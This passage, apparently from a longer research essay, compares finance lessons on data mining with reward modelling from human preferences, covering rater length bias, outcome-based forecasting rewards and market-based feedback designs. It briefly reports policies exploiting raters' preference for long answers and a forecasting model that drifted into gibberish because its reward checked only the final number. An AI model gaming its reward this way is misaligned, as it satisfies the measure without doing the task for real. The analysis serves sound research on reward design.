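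Many investors and academics also demand an economic rationale before they trust a pattern. They usually argue that a return which compensates investors for risk should last, because investors won't trade it away once they know about it. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, tested this by comparing 173 published predictors with predictors mined by blind search. They computed about 29,000 ratios from company accounts and selected those with t-statistics above 2 in the same periods as the published studies. After those periods, the published predictors kept 52% of their original returns and the mined ones kept 50%. Predictors that journals had explained by risk did no better than mined ones, and if anything did worse.

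This is strong evidence against trusting a rationale just because it passed peer review, but weaker evidence for unrestricted searching, because company accounts are already a sensible place to look for information about a company's value. The sample also ends with research published in 2016.

Finance has a related dispute over complex models. Kelly and colleagues reported in 2024 that forecasts of the stock market improved as they added thousands of artificial features, far more than they had months of data. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, reply that the apparent skill came from the market's historical average return. The models in question use ridge regression, which adds a penalty z for large weights. Guo and colleagues measure the resulting complexity by its effective degrees of freedom,

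$$\mathrm{EDF}(z) = 1 + \sum_j \frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+z},$$

where the d_j² describe how much the features vary in each direction. When z is very large, the sum disappears and the model has only one free parameter, an intercept equal to the historical average. A model with a thousand features can therefore be simpler in effect than one with 15.

In their tests, error fell as the models grew far beyond the number of observations, but never below the error of the simple average. Kelly and colleagues had left out the intercept and used features with nonzero averages, so their model could reproduce the historical average through those features. When Guo and colleagues centred the features, the forecasting power disappeared. This is the critics' account, and the dispute continues. On their account, an omitted factor still affected the forecasts through other inputs, just as length can still affect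 a score through a criterion for detail.

### Which lessons apply to preference data?

The warning about repeated testing applies directly to human feedback. Suppose a developer trains 20 reward models that are all truly 70% accurate, and tests each on its own 1,000 pairs. The best score will average about 72.7%, with the extra 2.7 points due to luck. Searches for bias have the same problem. If raters cared about none of 400 candidate principles, roughly the number that *Inverse Constitutional AI* generated, about 18 would still pass a threshold of 2. Developers can address both problems by keeping a final test set that they use only once.

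Higher significance thresholds do not filter out rater bias. If the longer answer wins 60% of 80,000 comparisons, the t-statistic for length is about 57, so length would pass any threshold proposed in finance.

New labels are also less informative than new market data. Investors are trying to predict later stock returns, so those returns can show that a forecast was bad, whatever the reasoning behind it. A new label from the same pool of raters only shows what those raters choose. For the same reason, the findings of Chen and colleagues don't count against limiting a reward to named criteria. Investors make money from an unexplained pattern that keeps predicting returns, but when such a pattern keeps predicting labels, it may be the bias the developer wants to remove.

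Rater biases are also unlikely to fade just because people know about them. In a market, investors who buy underpriced stocks push the price up, which shrinks the opportunity, and an overcorrection creates a new opportunity for traders on the other side. If a policy exploits raters' taste for long answers, raters see more of them, but nobody earns money by marking them down. Developers did react to length bias, but they had no comparable signal for when to stop, and several newer reward models overcorrected.

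The complexity argument is useful mainly as a reminder to include a simple baseline, such as always picking the longer answer. The WebGPT reward model only narrowly beat that baseline.

### Training on settled outcomes

A developer can avoid raters altogether when events settle the answer. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability p. Its reward was

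$$R = -(p-y)^2,$$

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true chance is q, the expected reward is −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p², which is highest at p = q. The model therefore does best by reporting its honest estimate. The size of the error, without the minus sign, is the Brier score, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Forecaster, on 1,265 later questions | Brier score | Calibration error |
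|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After 10,000 real questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| With about 100,000 generated questions added, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Lower is better in both columns. Training made the small model more accurate than o1 and better calibrated, meaning that events it called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. The market price still scored much better. The third row combines extra data with averaging, so it doesn't show how much either contributed.

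Market prices contained errors that traders could have exploited. In a simulation, four models, including o1 and the small model before training, each bought or sold one share on every test question at a cent worse than the quoted price, and all four made a profit. The combined model made $52 on an outlay of $433, nearly all of it on questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%. Real trades might have moved the prices and reduced the profit.

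Rewards based on outcomes can also produce bad behaviour. One common training algorithm rescales the rewards for each question, which shrinks the penalty for a confident mistake, and the resulting model put 39.3% of its forecasts in the top or bottom tenth of the scale. Without the rescaling, only 7.9% were that extreme, but the model began to mix Chinese with English and write gibberish, because the reward depended only on the final number. The researchers had to add penalties for nonsense and missing explanations, so the reward again included some judgement of the text's quality.

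*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists three further difficulties. First, outcomes are noisy and similar events are rare. Second, developers can't use events that the model already knows about from earlier training. Third, a model can easily get a yes-or-no question right for bad reasons, so it can earn reward without learning to reason properly.

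The noise is considerable. When events have a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% outscores one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 per question, while the difference on any single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The advantage reaches twice its standard error after roughly 340 settled questions. But these errors don't favour length, confidence or flattery, so they average out over more questions, unlike a bias that raters share.

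A developer could also train on the market price instead of the outcome. The price is less noisy than a single yes-or-no outcome, and it is available before the event. But the model would learn any error that the traders share.

The main limitation is that most requests to a chatbot have no outcome that could be used to score the response. No later event will show which of two condolence letters was better, or whether a summary left out the right details. Turtel and colleagues didn't train any of their models on human ratings of forecasts, so their results don't show how much better outcomes are than ratings as a reward when both are available. Neither El and Zou nor Wei and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward.

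### Could raters have something at stake?

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) suggests that language models could run markets for information, and that these markets could improve human feedback. Information is hard to sell because buyers want to inspect it first, and once they have inspected it they no longer need to pay. A language model could inspect it for the buyer, decide how much to bid, and then have its memory of the contents deleted.

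A rater with a real task could then buy help from the model under training, and the price would serve as the reward, measuring willingness to pay rather than approval. However, a buyer who can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one will pay for either, and the inspecting model may share a reward model's bias toward confident prose. The price would be more trustworthy if the buyer's earnings depended on the task's result. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh report no experiments and mention information markets only briefly, in a paper about other uses of markets in AI.

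Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, offer a more detailed design. They point out that sites such as Chatbot Arena give participants no incentives, while prediction markets need an event that settles the question. Their market takes bets on, for example, which of two language models is better at a given task. It also pays people to submit evidence, such as test questions with correct answers.

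The betting side uses a logarithmic scoring rule. A trader who moves the market's probability for an outcome from p to q receives b·ln(q/p) if that outcome wins, where b sets the stakes. Moving the probability from 50% to 80% earns 0.47b if the trader is right and loses 0.92b if not. In the new design, b falls as good evidence accumulates, so people who contribute early can earn more.

If no outside event settles the question, the evidence does. Once the market has collected K items, it computes the share θ_i that supports each option i and draws the winner at random with probability

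$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\theta_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j/\tau}}.$$

If one model answers 60% of the submitted questions correctly and the other answers 40%, the better model wins 88% of the time with τ = 0.1, but only 55% of the time with τ = 1. A higher τ makes it harder for one trader to change the result by withholding evidence, but the market also pays the wrong side more often.

Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader can gain only a limited amount by withholding evidence. Their model assumes that traders already have their evidence, so it ignores the cost of producing it. It also requires someone to reject false or irrelevant submissions. The usual method for questions without a known answer is to pay people according to how well their reports fit other people's, but its guarantees don't fully hold when the same people are also betting on the result. The proposal instead uses a language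 model as the judge and lets traders stake money to dispute its decisions.

A prediction market could work well for comparing models on mathematics, where anyone can check a submitted answer. It looks much less promising for matters of taste, where traders earn money by predicting which answer a panel of raters or a language model will prefer. A trader who knows that the judge likes long answers will bet on the longer one, and anyone who bets on a shorter but better answer will lose money.
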